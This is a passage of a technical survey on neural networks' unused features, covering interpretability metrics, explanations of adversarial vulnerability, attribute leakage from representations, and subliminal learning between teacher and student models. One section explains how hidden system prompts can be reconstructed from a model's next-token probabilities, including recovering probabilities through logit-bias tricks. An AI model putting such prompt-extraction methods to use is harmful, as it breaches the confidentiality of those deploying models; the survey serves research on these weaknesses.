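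Some questions named the colour, but properties that the question did not mention also affected the scores. Colour barely changed the balance between "Yes" and "No", but it clearly changed the rest of the output. A feature that has no effect on the answer researchers record can still affect scores they do not examine.

### Interpretability scores and feature strength

Researchers often use the sparse autoencoders described in the previous section to look for features without choosing a property in advance. To judge the results, they have a language model write an explanation of each feature and test whether the explanation predicts where the feature is active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to trained Pythia models and to versions with random weights in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. The scores were often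 similar, especially for the larger models. They fell to about chance only when the researchers gave each word a new random input vector every time it appeared.

Features in the random models mostly responded to one word or a few, while those in the later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of words, which suggests that they were more abstract. A high score can therefore mean only that the network has passed on recognisable parts of its input, as the untrained networks in the second section did. It doesn't show that training created the feature or that the network uses it.

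A feature's strength is also a poor guide to its importance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to output two independent features of a list of 32 ones and zeros. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned to output both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in the last hidden layer. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The easy feature had an advantage before training, since a linear classifier could read it from an untrained network with at least 98 per cent accuracy.

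In a plot of the two directions of greatest variation, the network seemed to represent only the easy feature, even though half of its output depended on the hard one. Dai and colleagues kept only the strongest directions, partly to restrict their probe to features the model uses, but Lampinen and colleagues show that such a method can leave out a feature the network relies on. It can also keep a direction that has large variation but no effect on the output, because later layers don't use it.

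### Features that are inert only on the tested inputs

Even a perfect patching experiment tests only the values that occur in its inputs. Suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(h − 10), and h lies between −1 and 1 for every test input. Removing h or replacing it with its value from another test input leaves the neuron at zero, but an unfamiliar input with h = 12 would raise it to 2. This case fits Makelov and colleagues' formal definition of a dormant direction, in which values that occur in the data make almost no difference to the output, but some other value changes it substantially.

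The choice of inputs can reverse a result in practice too. If Dai and colleagues had tested only the slow, noisy source, the prediction based on the latest symbol would have seemed to have no effect on the output.

A change along an exact null space, like that of a classifier's readout, cannot affect the output for any input. Features in middle layers usually have no single null space to inspect, so calling one "unused" means only that researchers found no effect on the outputs they measured, for the inputs they tried.

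## Whether unused detail makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a network misclassifies it, although a person would still classify it correctly. The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the input x and keeps the size of δ within a limit ε. Size can mean the length of δ as a vector or the largest change to any single pixel. For example, a limit of 8/255 on the largest change lets the attacker shift each colour value in a picture by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is hard to see.

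Attackers usually find δ with projected gradient descent (PGD). They calculate how the loss depends on each pixel, move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, cut back any change beyond the limit, and repeat. Ordinary image classifiers have almost no defence against this. In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) trained a ResNet-34 that classified 93.9 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but none under attacks limited to 4/255.

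Unused detail is an obvious possible cause of adversarial vulnerability, because training does not correct a response that never affects the training loss. Researchers have proposed at least four explanations of adversarial examples, which differ on whether the features responsible helped reduce that loss.

### Directions along which the training data never vary

As the second section showed, plain gradient descent never changes the part of a neuron's weights that is orthogonal to every training input, so that part keeps its random starting value. Melamed and colleagues calculate how much harm these leftover weights can do in a network with one hidden layer. Suppose inputs have d numbers, the training data never vary along ℓ of the d directions, and k of the m hidden neurons are active for a given input. With standard starting weights, the gradient of the output along the unvaried directions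 almost certainly has a length of at least

√(kℓ / 2md).

If half the neurons are active and half the directions are unvaried, the slope is about 0.35. Suppose a positive output means "dog" and the output is 5. If the slope stayed the same, a perturbation of length 14 would bring the output down to zero. An input of d numbers, each about 1 in size, has a length of about √d, which is 100 for 10,000 numbers and 1,000 for a million. The perturbation is therefore about 14 per cent of the length of the smaller input and 1.4 per cent of the length of the larger one. The output grows only slowly with d, because the gradient of the loss almost vanishes once the network classifies the training data confidently.

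A steep slope at one point does not prove that the output changes sign, so Melamed and colleagues also construct a perturbation. To lower a positive output, they add up the leftover weights of the neurons that lower the output and subtract those of the neurons that raise it. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so this perturbation moves each neuron the intended way with little interference from the others. Its direction is the same for every input, but the length needed varies.

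The guarantee for this perturbation is much weaker than the slope suggests. In the example, if a quarter of the neurons are active and push against the current answer, the proven upper limit on the perturbation's length is about 320, which is more than three times the length of the 10,000-number input and about a third of the length of the million-number one. The proof also requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)log(m²d), so for images with 784 pixels it would cover at most three hidden neurons. Melamed and colleagues describe this requirement as a limitation of their proof technique, and the bound on the slope does not need it.

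The proposed remedies make the leftover weights smaller. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of 1/(d√2) instead of the usual 1/√d, the slope is at most 1/√d, and an attacker has to change the input by an amount roughly equal to the input's own length. Weight decay shrinks the slope in proportion to the leftover weights. With the settings used in the second section, these weights shrink to 0.67 per cent of their original size after 100,000 steps, so the perturbation needed in the example would grow from 14 to about 2,100.

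Melamed and colleagues tested how starting weights affect the robustness of a three-layer network, using MNIST digits that they had reduced to 32 directions of variation. Smaller starting weights in the first layer made the network more robust to unrestricted attacks and to attacks along directions in which the digits did not vary. They made almost no difference to its robustness to attacks within the 32 directions.

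Under this explanation, training certainly doesn't reward the feature that makes the network vulnerable. But real photographs, like the MNIST digits in the first section, meet the condition only roughly. In CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 directions hold 95 per cent of the variation, and gradient descent still acts weakly on the weights along the other directions.

### Small mixtures of features inside each neuron

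Allen-Zhu and Li locate the fault in weights that training has changed. In their model, each input combines a few out of d possible features, plus noise:

x = Σ zⱼMⱼ + ξ.

The directions Mⱼ are perpendicular unit vectors, and only about k of the strengths zⱼ are nonzero. The label is the sign of Σ w*ⱼzⱼ. The coefficients w*ⱼ can be positive or negative but are similar in magnitude, so every feature helps predict the label.

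Ordinary training produces many neurons that each specialise in one feature, j. The weights of such a neuron are approximately

w ≈ Θ(1)Mⱼ + Σ Θ(k/d) w*ⱼ′Mⱼ′ (over every other feature j′),

where Θ stands for a quantity of the given size, up to a constant factor. The first term is the feature itself. The sum is what Allen-Zhu and Li call a dense mixture, a trace of every other feature.

To see why the mixture is dangerous, suppose the constants and every w*ⱼ are 1, d is 10,000 and k is 28. An input of length 1 then contains 28 features with strengths of 0.19 or −0.19. Suppose also that each feature has its own neuron to detect it, and that a threshold sets the neuron's output to zero when the feature is absent. Each trace has a weight of 0.0028, and the contributions of the few features in a natural input partly cancel, so the mixture usually adds only about 0.003 to a neuron's value.

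An attacker can instead lower all 10,000 features by 0.002, a perturbation of length 0.2. This lowers each active neuron's value by 0.002 through its specialised part and by another 10,000 × 0.0028 × 0.002 = 0.056 through the mixture. Across the 28 active neurons, the output falls by about 1.6, enough to reverse the sign of a typical output of about 1. Without the mixtures, it would fall by less than 0.06.

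Gradient descent creates the mixtures because it pushes each neuron towards whatever correlates with the label among the inputs that activate it. Every feature correlates slightly with the label, so each neuron picks up a little of every feature, even if it starts out detecting only one. Feature contamination, described in the fourth section, similarly adds unwanted features to neurons, but those features do not predict the label.

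Collecting more data does not solve the problem, because the theorem holds even with unlimited training data. It also holds with weight decay and for very long training. The mixtures hardly depend on the random starting weights, so the same perturbation can fool networks trained separately.

Adversarial training does work. It attacks the current network at each step and trains it on the attacked inputs with their original labels. These inputs vary strongly along the mixture, so the mixture raises the loss and gradient descent removes it. Ordinary inputs barely activate the mixture, so ordinary training does almost nothing to remove it. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that, in their model, adversarial training with a one-step attack protects against every perturbation of the same size while changing the weights only slightly. They call this feature purification because it removes the impurities and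 keeps the network's features.

Adversarial training raised the ResNet-34's accuracy under attack from zero to between 42 and 62 per cent, depending on the attack, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary images from 93.9 per cent to between 66 and 84 per cent. In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li kept the early layers of an adversarially trained ResNet-34 and retrained the later ones in the ordinary way. Accuracy under attack fell back to zero, so robust features in the early layers did not protect the network. Neither result shows that mixtures caused the vulnerability. The evidence for mixtures in deep networks is less direct, and comes mainly from pictures of what individual neurons respond to, which look cleaner after adversarial training, and from weights that stay closely aligned with their earlier values.

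Zhou and Pei (2025), in *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, use the same formula to explain part of the lost accuracy. When a network begins to learn a second useful feature, it also picks up a mixture that adversarial training has not yet removed. This makes images that the network already recognised by the first feature easier to attack. In their example, which uses illustrative numbers rather than measurements from a network, 60 per cent of images contain both features and 20 per cent contain each one alone. Learning the second feature raises the average error under attack by about 0.15, so adversarial training may leave that feature out.

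Training rewards each feature in a dense mixture, because each one predicts the label and has neurons of its own. Training also puts a trace of each feature in all the other neurons, but these traces have so little effect on natural inputs that the network would perform about as well without them.

### Features with overlapping directions

Features that a layer stores in superposition cannot all have perpendicular directions. Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that this overlap could make networks vulnerable to attack.

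Suppose a network represents each image with two numbers and stores "dog" along (1, 0), "snow" along (0.6, 0.8) and "palm tree" along (0.6, −0.8). It detects a dog when the dot product of the representation with (1, 0) is above 0.7. Because the directions for "snow" and "palm tree" both overlap with the direction for "dog", a snowy field or a beach with palm trees scores 0.6 without a dog, just below the threshold. A picture with both snow and palm trees would score 1.2, and the network would falsely detect a dog. Training rarely corrects this because snow and palm trees seldom occur together.

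An attacker could produce the same error by adding both features at a strength of 0.6, which gives a score of 0.72. With more features, the attacker can add each one at a much lower strength. If 100 features each overlap with "dog" by 0.1, adding each at a strength of 0.08 gives a score of 0.8.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derive the best attack on a simple classifier. A matrix Wₑ turns the input into a short representation, and the score for each class is the dot product of that representation with the class's direction, w. To move an input from class j to class k, the most effective perturbation of a given length is

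δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ).

In a trained network of this kind, the attack changes the evidence for an unrelated class i roughly in proportion to wᵢ · (wₖ − wⱼ). That evidence stays the same only if the class's direction, wᵢ, is perpendicular to wₖ − wⱼ.

The researchers tested this on artificial inputs that list evidence for each class. The right answer is the class with the most evidence, so they could check that an attack had not changed it. The PGD attack does not use the formula, but the cosine between its perturbations and those the formula predicted was between 0.92 and 0.97, compared with about zero for random directions. When the representation had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

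Overlap can also explain why attacks on one network often work on another. When the classes' evidence was independent in the training data, networks with different random seeds arranged their features differently, and 5 per cent of attacks transferred. When classes occurred together in pairs, 33 per cent transferred. When the pattern of co-occurrence linked all the classes in a ring, every network had to arrange its features in nearly the same way, and 98 per cent transferred.

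Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition affects robustness and whether robustness affects superposition. Their networks compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. When the researchers made each feature rarer in the data, the networks stored more features per dimension and became easier to attack, except for a dip where features settled into opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. In one closely compared pair of networks, features overlapped about twice as much on average in the ordinary network as in the robust one. Adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition predicted, so superposition was not the only influence.

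Overlap is unavoidable in many real classifiers. A ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, for example, scores 1,000 classes using a representation of 512 numbers. Gorton and Lewis could not change the superposition in such a network, so they compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-18. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the representations of the more robust versions more accurately with the same number of active features. PGD attacks also raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351. Both results fit the superposition account but are indirect evidence for it, because a representation that varies in fewer directions is also easier to reconstruct, and other unusual inputs might also activate many features.

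Stevinson and colleagues tested vision transformers with a narrow layer inserted before the readout. For each successful attack, they measured how far the attack pushed the image towards every class other than the original and the target. The table shows how closely this pattern correlated with the one predicted from the overlap between class directions.

| Dimensions per class | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
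|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.34 |

The correlation is high only when the layer is so narrow that it may also reduce accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network with two dimensions for ten classes classified only 58.7 per cent of ordinary images correctly. When the researchers increased weight decay 20-fold in networks without a narrow layer, the effective number of dimensions fell from 29 to 6 and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Weight decay protects against leftover random weights, but it may therefore make attacks through overlapping features easier.

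When weight decay was weak and the network had no narrow layer, overlap between the CIFAR-10 classes predicted little about the attacks. Overlap between features in earlier layers might still matter, but these correlations do not measure it. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial vulnerability, but do not claim it is necessary.

This explanation also doesn't require unused features. In the artificial classifiers, every overlapping feature was evidence for some class. An unused feature can add to the overlap, but the autoencoder experiments by Samanta and colleagues suggest that training shrinks unused features that disturb other outputs. Training should not shrink them if the disturbance appears only in combinations that never occur in the training data.

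### Predictive but fragile features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute adversarial examples to patterns that people cannot recognise. These patterns predict the label well, but a small perturbation can reverse them. With two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive, and robust if the average stays positive under the worst allowed perturbation.

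Suppose an animal's shape gives a value of 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, while a faint texture averages 0.1 for dogs and −0.1 for cats. An attacker who can shift either value by 0.3 can lower the average for dogs to 0.7 for shape and −0.2 for texture. The texture is non-robust, but it still helps classify ordinary images, so using it lowers the network's training loss.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the main experiments on CIFAR-10. They perturbed each training image until a trained network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labelled it as that class. A picture of a dog might be labelled "ship", which would look like a mistake to a person. A new network trained only on these images still classified 62.0 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The perturbations must therefore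 have contained patterns that also occur in natural images of the target class.

In a harder version, the new label was always the next class in the list. A network that relied on the visible object would consistently mislabel ordinary test images, but the new network still labelled 33.4 per cent of them correctly.

Non-robust features are also useful in medical images. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random relabelling on five sets of medical images, and the resulting networks did much better than guessing on every set. On tissue slides, accuracy was 59.2 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. The researchers also compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which rely less on non-robust features. The corrupted images in the table had artificial changes such as noise, blur or altered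 contrast.

| Test images | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, original | 88.6% | 76.1% |
| Tissue slides, corrupted | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans, original | 82.9% | 72.6% |
| Retinal scans, corrupted | 27.7% | 60.9% |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on the original images in all five sets and raised it on the corrupted images in every set except the chest X-rays for pneumonia. A hospital that expects its scanners or image quality to change might accept lower accuracy on ordinary images. The experiment used images of only 32 by 32 pixels. The ordinary networks had not been trained on corrupted images, and such training might have narrowed the gap. Adversarial training also makes a network more tolerant of small pixel changes in general, so the gain on corrupted images may not come entirely from ignoring non-robust features.

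Fragile features may cause errors even when nobody has altered the image. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, looked for ImageNet photographs that an ordinary network gets wrong and an adversarially trained one gets right. Across 17 comparisons, these made up 3 to 5 per cent of the 50,000 test photographs. The opposite case was more common in every comparison. For a ResNet-50, for example, only the adversarially trained network was right on 2,140 photographs, and only the ordinary one was right on 5,002.

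After the researchers removed fine detail from the 2,140 photographs, the ordinary network classified 31.8 per cent of them correctly. Adding that detail to other photographs produced the same wrong answer only 0.17 per cent of the time, so the detail causes the error only in combination with the rest of the picture. Cropping 2 per cent from the edges removed 738 photographs from the group and brought in 873 new ones, which suggests a weakness in the network rather than a fixed set of bad photographs. However, two ordinary networks with different random seeds would also disagree on some photographs, and small changes would correct some of their errors. Without a comparison against such a pair, the 3 to 5 per cent cannot all count as errors caused by fragile features.

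### How much each explanation accounts for

The explanations differ on whether an attack on one network should also work on another. Attacks that rely on leftover random weights should not transfer, because those weights differ between networks. Fragile features are in the data itself, so attacks that use them should transfer between networks that have learned the same features.

Crawford and colleagues use this difference to classify attacks. They train four networks that differ from the attacked one only in their random seed, and measure how much the perturbation changes the four networks' average output. They then divide that change by the typical difference in output between natural images of the original and target classes. A score near 1 means that the perturbation affects the other networks about as much as a real change of class would. If the score is near 0, the attack exploits a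 weakness specific to the attacked network, which Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial bug. The table gives results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, with scores below 0.1 counted as bugs.

| Largest change to a pixel | Accuracy under attack | Successful attacks that were bugs |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Bugs are common among the weakest attacks and almost absent at 8/255. The table covers only the attacks that PGD finds. Crawford and colleagues also designed attacks to leave the other networks' answers unchanged, using a method that Nakkiran proposed in 2019. These attacks succeeded at 16/255, so the network still had weaknesses of its own, but PGD does not normally exploit them at that strength. A network trained on images perturbed in this way, with the target classes as labels, classified only about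 11 per cent of ordinary images correctly, which confirms that the perturbations contained few patterns that help to recognise the target class.

Leftover random weights could account for some of the bugs, but probably not all. Crawford and colleagues found that bugs lie where the loss changes sharply with small changes to the image. Sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that favours weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly, reduced the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3 to 27.8 per cent and raised accuracy under attack from 66.5 to 79.1 per cent. Changing the features that networks share still took a perturbation with an average length of 0.38, the same as after ordinary training. Adversarial training increased this to 1.61.

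It is harder to choose between explanations for the attacks that do transfer, which are the large majority at 8/255. Fragile features and dense mixtures both predict transfer, as does superposition when networks arrange their features alike. The relabelling experiment does not rule out any of these explanations, because in Allen-Zhu and Li's model the attack moves the input along Σ w*ⱼMⱼ, the same combination of features that defines the label, so a new network could learn the label from the perturbations. Gorton and Lewis likewise suggest that attacks through overlapping features contain combinations of useful ones.

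These explanations may partly describe the same weakness, because Ilyas and colleagues describe patterns in the data, while mixtures and superposition concern how a network encodes those patterns. Stevinson and colleagues point out that the same feature could be robust in a network that gives it a direction perpendicular to those of other features, and fragile in one where it overlaps with them.

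Another result from Crawford and colleagues supports this view. They made a training set from the features of an adversarially trained network, which should have removed the fragile patterns. An ordinary network trained on this set classified 42.2 per cent of images correctly under attacks of 3/255, compared with 3.7 per cent after training on the original images. At 8/255, however, its accuracy was 2.0 per cent, compared with 61.6 per cent for the adversarially trained network. The attacks again mostly used features that other networks shared. Fragility therefore seems to depend on how a network processes an image as well as on what the image contains.

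In ordinary image classifiers, detail that training never rewarded probably explains only a small part of the attacks that PGD finds at the usual strengths. It may explain more of the weakest attacks, and more in networks with large starting weights, little weight decay and training data that do not vary along many directions. Most of the remaining attacks appear to come from features that help with the task but that the network encodes in a way an attacker can exploit. To measure how much mixtures, overlap and fragile patterns each contribute to these attacks, researchers would need to remove them one at a time from the same large network, and Gorton and Lewis note that no method yet exists for removing superposition this way.

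## How unused detail can leak private information or pass traits between models

An adversarial example makes a network give a wrong answer, but other attacks exploit the extra detail in a network's representations or outputs without changing the answer. Someone who sees these representations or outputs may be able to work out private facts about the input. A second model that learns to reproduce them may also acquire abilities or preferences that they do not seem to contain.

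### Private attributes in a classifier's representations

Some systems split a network between a user's device and a server. The device runs the first layers and sends only the resulting representation, so the server never receives the original photograph or text. *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (2019) tested how much private information such a representation contains. Song and Shmatikov trained classifiers on seven datasets, then trained a second network to predict a sensitive attribute from each classifier's last hidden layer. In the table, guessing means always choosing the most common value.

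| Data | Trained task | Hidden attribute | Guessing | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records | Risk of death | Age group | 16.0% | 32.5% |
| Faces (UTKFace) | Gender | Race | 42.5% | 62.2% |
| Faces (FaceScrub) | Gender | Identity, among 500 people | 1.4% | 33.7% |
| Places | Indoor or outdoor | Scene type, among 365 | 1.4% | 31.0% |
| Tweets | Author's age | Author, among 151 | 6.9% | 38.5% |
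| Yelp reviews | Review score | Author, among 137 | 15.9% | 33.1% |
| Photo albums | Person's identity | Whether two faces come from one photo | 68.5% | 88.0% |

Song and Shmatikov call this overlearning. A person's identity is a finer version of the gender label, as breed is a finer version of "dog". But guessing identity from gender alone would succeed less than 3 per cent of the time, so the representation held far more information than the label. Race is a clearer example of an unrelated attribute because it was almost uncorrelated with gender in the data.

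Untrained networks also pass on much of their input, so the comparison with guessing does not show that training created this information, though the privacy risk is the same either way. When Song and Shmatikov trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race, an attacker could still recover the race of new faces 61 to 62 per cent of the time, almost as often as before, so the classifiers did not need racial differences in their training data to encode race.

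An attacker who has the classifier's weights can also repurpose it. Song and Shmatikov kept the trained early layers, added new ones, and fine-tuned the result to predict the hidden attribute, using 2 to 10 per cent as much data as the original training. Compared with a network trained from scratch on the same small dataset, the repurposed network was 7 to 15 percentage points more accurate at identifying people from their faces and 7 to 13 points more accurate at identifying who wrote a tweet. These gains are better evidence that training for the original task produced features useful for the hidden one. There was no consistent gain in predicting age from the medical records.

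Privacy laws such as the European Union's GDPR require organisations to disclose why they collect data. Song and Shmatikov point out that a model's stated task does not reveal what else someone could use it for, even after its owner has deleted the training data.

### Why censoring gives limited protection

A developer can try to remove a sensitive attribute during training. Adversarial censoring trains a second network to predict the attribute from the representation, while the classifier learns both to perform its task and to make that prediction fail. Information-theoretic censoring instead maximises

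I(z; y) − β I(z; x) − λ I(z; s),

where z is the representation, y the label, x the input and s the sensitive attribute. The first term rewards information about the label, and the others penalise information about the input in general and the attribute in particular. The table shows the effects of both methods. Song and Shmatikov did not report the second for text.

| Hidden attribute | Recovered, uncensored | Adversarial | Information-theoretic | Task accuracy, uncensored | Adversarial | Information-theoretic |
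|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 62.2% | 53.3% | 53.3% | 90.4% | 90.2% | 88.2% |
| Face identity | 33.7% | 30.2% | 10.6% | 98.8% | 97.9% | 97.7% |
| Scene type | 31.0% | 12.6% | 2.3% | 91.4% | 90.8% | 89.8% |
| Author of a tweet | 38.5% | 34.3% | – | 76.2% | 58.0% | – |
| Same photo | 88.0% | 70.0% | 82.0% | 77.3% | 52.0% | 29.6% |

Song and Shmatikov's results are more mixed than their conclusion that censoring cannot suppress overlearned information. Information-theoretic censoring reduced the recovery of scene type almost to chance while lowering task accuracy by only 1.6 points. But for tweets and photo albums, censoring badly damaged performance on the original task.

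Censored representations can also retain sensitive information that a simple attack fails to recover. Song and Shmatikov trained a separate network to predict the sensitive attribute, then learned to map the censored representations to that network's uncensored ones. Under adversarial censoring, this raised the recovery of face identity from 30.2 to 40.4 per cent. A mapping cannot add information about a particular face, so the censored representation must still have contained it in a form that the simpler attack could not use. The mapping helped much less against information-theoretic censoring, where recovery of scene type rose from 2.3 to 3.1 per cent.

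Censoring one layer may also leave others exposed. After Song and Shmatikov censored the last hidden layer of the face classifier, a network repurposed from an earlier layer still beat training from scratch by about 6 to 7 points. Light censoring of the first layer removed nearly all of this advantage and lowered performance on the original task by 1.7 points, but strong censoring lowered it by 45 points. Both methods need training examples in which the attribute varies, so they could not have removed race from the classifiers trained on a single race.

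A more recent defence changes the input instead of the network. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) deals with language models that infer personal attributes from what people write. The method assumes that users cannot control the attacker's model or instructions, so it rewrites their text before the attacker sees it, to make the model guess wrongly or refuse to answer. Rewriting could also protect a representation, but only if the device computes it from the rewritten text.

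### Reconstructing a hidden prompt

Companies that deploy a language model often place hidden instructions before the user's text. Outsiders cannot see the model's representations, but some services reveal the probabilities of possible next tokens. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) shows how to reconstruct entire prompts from these probabilities.

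Let h be the model's last representation, with D numbers, and let wᵢ be the readout's row of weights for token i. The model turns the scores wᵢ · h into probabilities pᵢ by exponentiating them and dividing by their total. That total is the same for every token, so it cancels when one subtracts the log-probability of a reference token r:

log pᵢ − log pᵣ = (wᵢ − wᵣ) · h.

Each difference is one linear equation in h. With D independent equations, an attacker can recover h up to a linear transformation that depends on the unknown readout. This takes D + 1 probabilities rather than one for every token in the vocabulary. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, Nazir and colleagues estimate that an attacker needs about 4,600 probabilities instead of all 100,277.

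An attacker can work out these probabilities even if a service doesn't list them directly. OpenAI's interface reported the probability of the most likely token and let users raise the score of any other token. An attacker could find the smallest increase that made a token the most likely, then use it to calculate that token's original probability.

Nazir and colleagues collected the compressed probabilities over many generated tokens, because some parts of a prompt affect only later tokens. They then trained a second language model on two million example prompts to reconstruct the prompt from these probabilities. The table shows how often it reproduced a prompt exactly.

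| Test prompts | Llama 2 Chat, best earlier method | Llama 2 Chat, new method | Llama 3 Instruct, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions similar to the training prompts | 23.4% | 51.1% | 32.6% |
| Coding requests | 16.9% | 60.5% | 21.6% |
| Conversations | 6.6% | 13.0% | 5.1% |

The Llama 2 figures are based on 64 generated tokens and the Llama 3 figures on 32, which explains a small part of the difference between the two models' results. Most of the improvement over earlier methods came from using more than one token, since the new method recovered only 24.3 per cent of the first group of prompts from a single token.

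This attack needs less access than SIPIT but is less reliable. SIPIT recovers a text from its representations at every position. The attacker must also run the target model on many known prompts to produce training data. Withholding the probabilities would block this method, though an earlier one that uses only the generated text still recovered 21.1 per cent of the first group from Llama 2 Chat. With the version of Llama 2 without chat training, the best of several direct requests to repeat the prompt recovered 61.5 per cent of coding requests, which was more than the new method did.

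### A digit classifier that never sees a digit

Outputs can also pass abilities from one model to another. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated their simplest demonstration, which has four steps:

1. Create a network with random weights, ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three auxiliary outputs with no assigned meaning. Make two copies, a teacher and a student.
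2. Train the teacher to classify MNIST digits, scoring only its ten digit outputs.
3. Show both networks images of random noise, and train the student to match the teacher's three auxiliary outputs.
4. Test the student on real digits, using its ten digit outputs.

The student's training data included no digits, no labels and none of the teacher's digit outputs. Over 100 runs, the student still classified an average of 55.3 per cent of test digits correctly, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing. Single runs ranged from 26 to 76 per cent.

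The teacher's loss does not use the auxiliary outputs, so their readout weights receive no gradient and keep their starting values. But the outputs are computed from hidden layers that the teacher's training has changed, so their values on any image change too. The student can match the new values by changing its own hidden layers in a similar way.

### Why the shared start matters

For example, suppose a network has two weights, a and b, that both start at 1. Its digit output is a − b, and its auxiliary output is 2a + b. To raise the digit output, gradient descent increases a and decreases b by the same amount.

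| Network | (a, b) | Digit output | Auxiliary output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared start | (1, 1) | 0 | 3 |
| Teacher after training | (1.5, 0.5) | 1 | 3.5 |
| Student after matching the teacher | (1.2, 1.1) | 0.1 | 3.5 |
| Student with a different start | (1, 2) | −1 | 4 |
| The same student after matching | (0.8, 1.9) | −1.1 | 3.5 |

The student from the shared start has to raise its auxiliary output by 0.5. Gradient descent changes *a* twice as much as *b*, because *a* has twice the effect on that output. The digit output also rises, although the student's loss doesn't include it. The other student has to lower its auxiliary output only because it had a different starting point, and its digit output falls too.

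The rise does not depend on a lucky choice of auxiliary output. If that output were a + 2b, the teacher's training would lower it from 3 to 2.5. The student would match this by moving to (0.9, 0.8), and its digit output would again rise to 0.1.

In general, let g be the gradient of the digit loss at the shared start, and let the matrix J record how each auxiliary output responds to each weight. One small training step with learning rate ηₜ changes the teacher's weights by −ηₜg and its auxiliary outputs by −ηₜJg. If the student minimises half the squared difference between the two sets of outputs with learning rate η, its first step is

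Δθ = −ηηₜ JᵀJg.

To find the effect on the digit loss, multiply this step by g:

g · Δθ = −ηηₜ |Jg|².

A squared length cannot be negative, so for small steps the digit loss falls or stays the same. The square appears because the same J converts the teacher's change into changes in the auxiliary outputs and then converts the student's correction into changes in its weights. If the student starts from different weights, its J is different, and most of the gap between the outputs comes from the two random starts. The two factors then no longer match, so there is no reason to expect the digit loss to fall.

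### Alignment over many steps

This argument covers one small step by each network, but real training takes hundreds. Kitkana and Arora therefore measured the angle between the student's training gradient and the gradient that would improve digit classification. The two gradients partly aligned on 78 per cent of steps, but the average cosine was only 0.0075, close to a right angle.

To test whether such a weak alignment matters, the researchers removed the shared component from the student's gradient whenever the alignment was positive. Accuracy fell to 10.1 per cent, although the student matched the auxiliary outputs as well as before. The alignment is therefore necessary for the transfer in this experiment, but the test slightly overstates the alignment's importance because it kept the steps that made classification worse.

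Kitkana and Arora also tried a defence called liminal training, which other researchers had reported to work in small language models. It penalises the student for moving its auxiliary outputs away from their starting values. The penalty is at full strength during the first pass through the data, then gradually declines to zero. It weakened the alignment early on, but the student caught up as the penalty declined. Final accuracy was 49.0 per cent, compared with 55.3 per cent without the defence. Removing the shared component works much better, but it requires knowing which trait to block and having labelled examples of it.

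### What determines how much transfers

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, separate the parts of the network that the matrix J combines. Let K measure how far a weight change that alters the hidden features on a noise image also alters them on a real digit. Let W_z and W_h be the readouts for the digit and auxiliary outputs. After one step by each network, the student's digit scores change by

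Δz ≈ −ηηₜ MMᵀ∇ℓ, with M = W_z K W_hᵀ,

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the teacher's loss with respect to its digit scores. Like the squared length above, MMᵀ cannot reverse the direction of improvement. The formula also implies that transfer has to pass through the hidden layers, and that a small number of auxiliary outputs limits it. Li and colleagues tested the first implication on a network with one hidden layer.

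| How the student learned | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| Shared start, all weights trained | 75.2% |
| Shared start, only hidden weights trained | 73.1% |
| Shared start, only auxiliary readout trained | 8.4% |
| Different start | 9.5% |
| No training | 8.4% |

Accuracy rose steeply as auxiliary outputs increased from one to between five and ten, then levelled off at about 83 per cent. The two-weight example shows why more outputs help. If the student also had to match a second auxiliary output, a + 3b, the only solution would be (1.5, 0.5), the teacher's exact weights.

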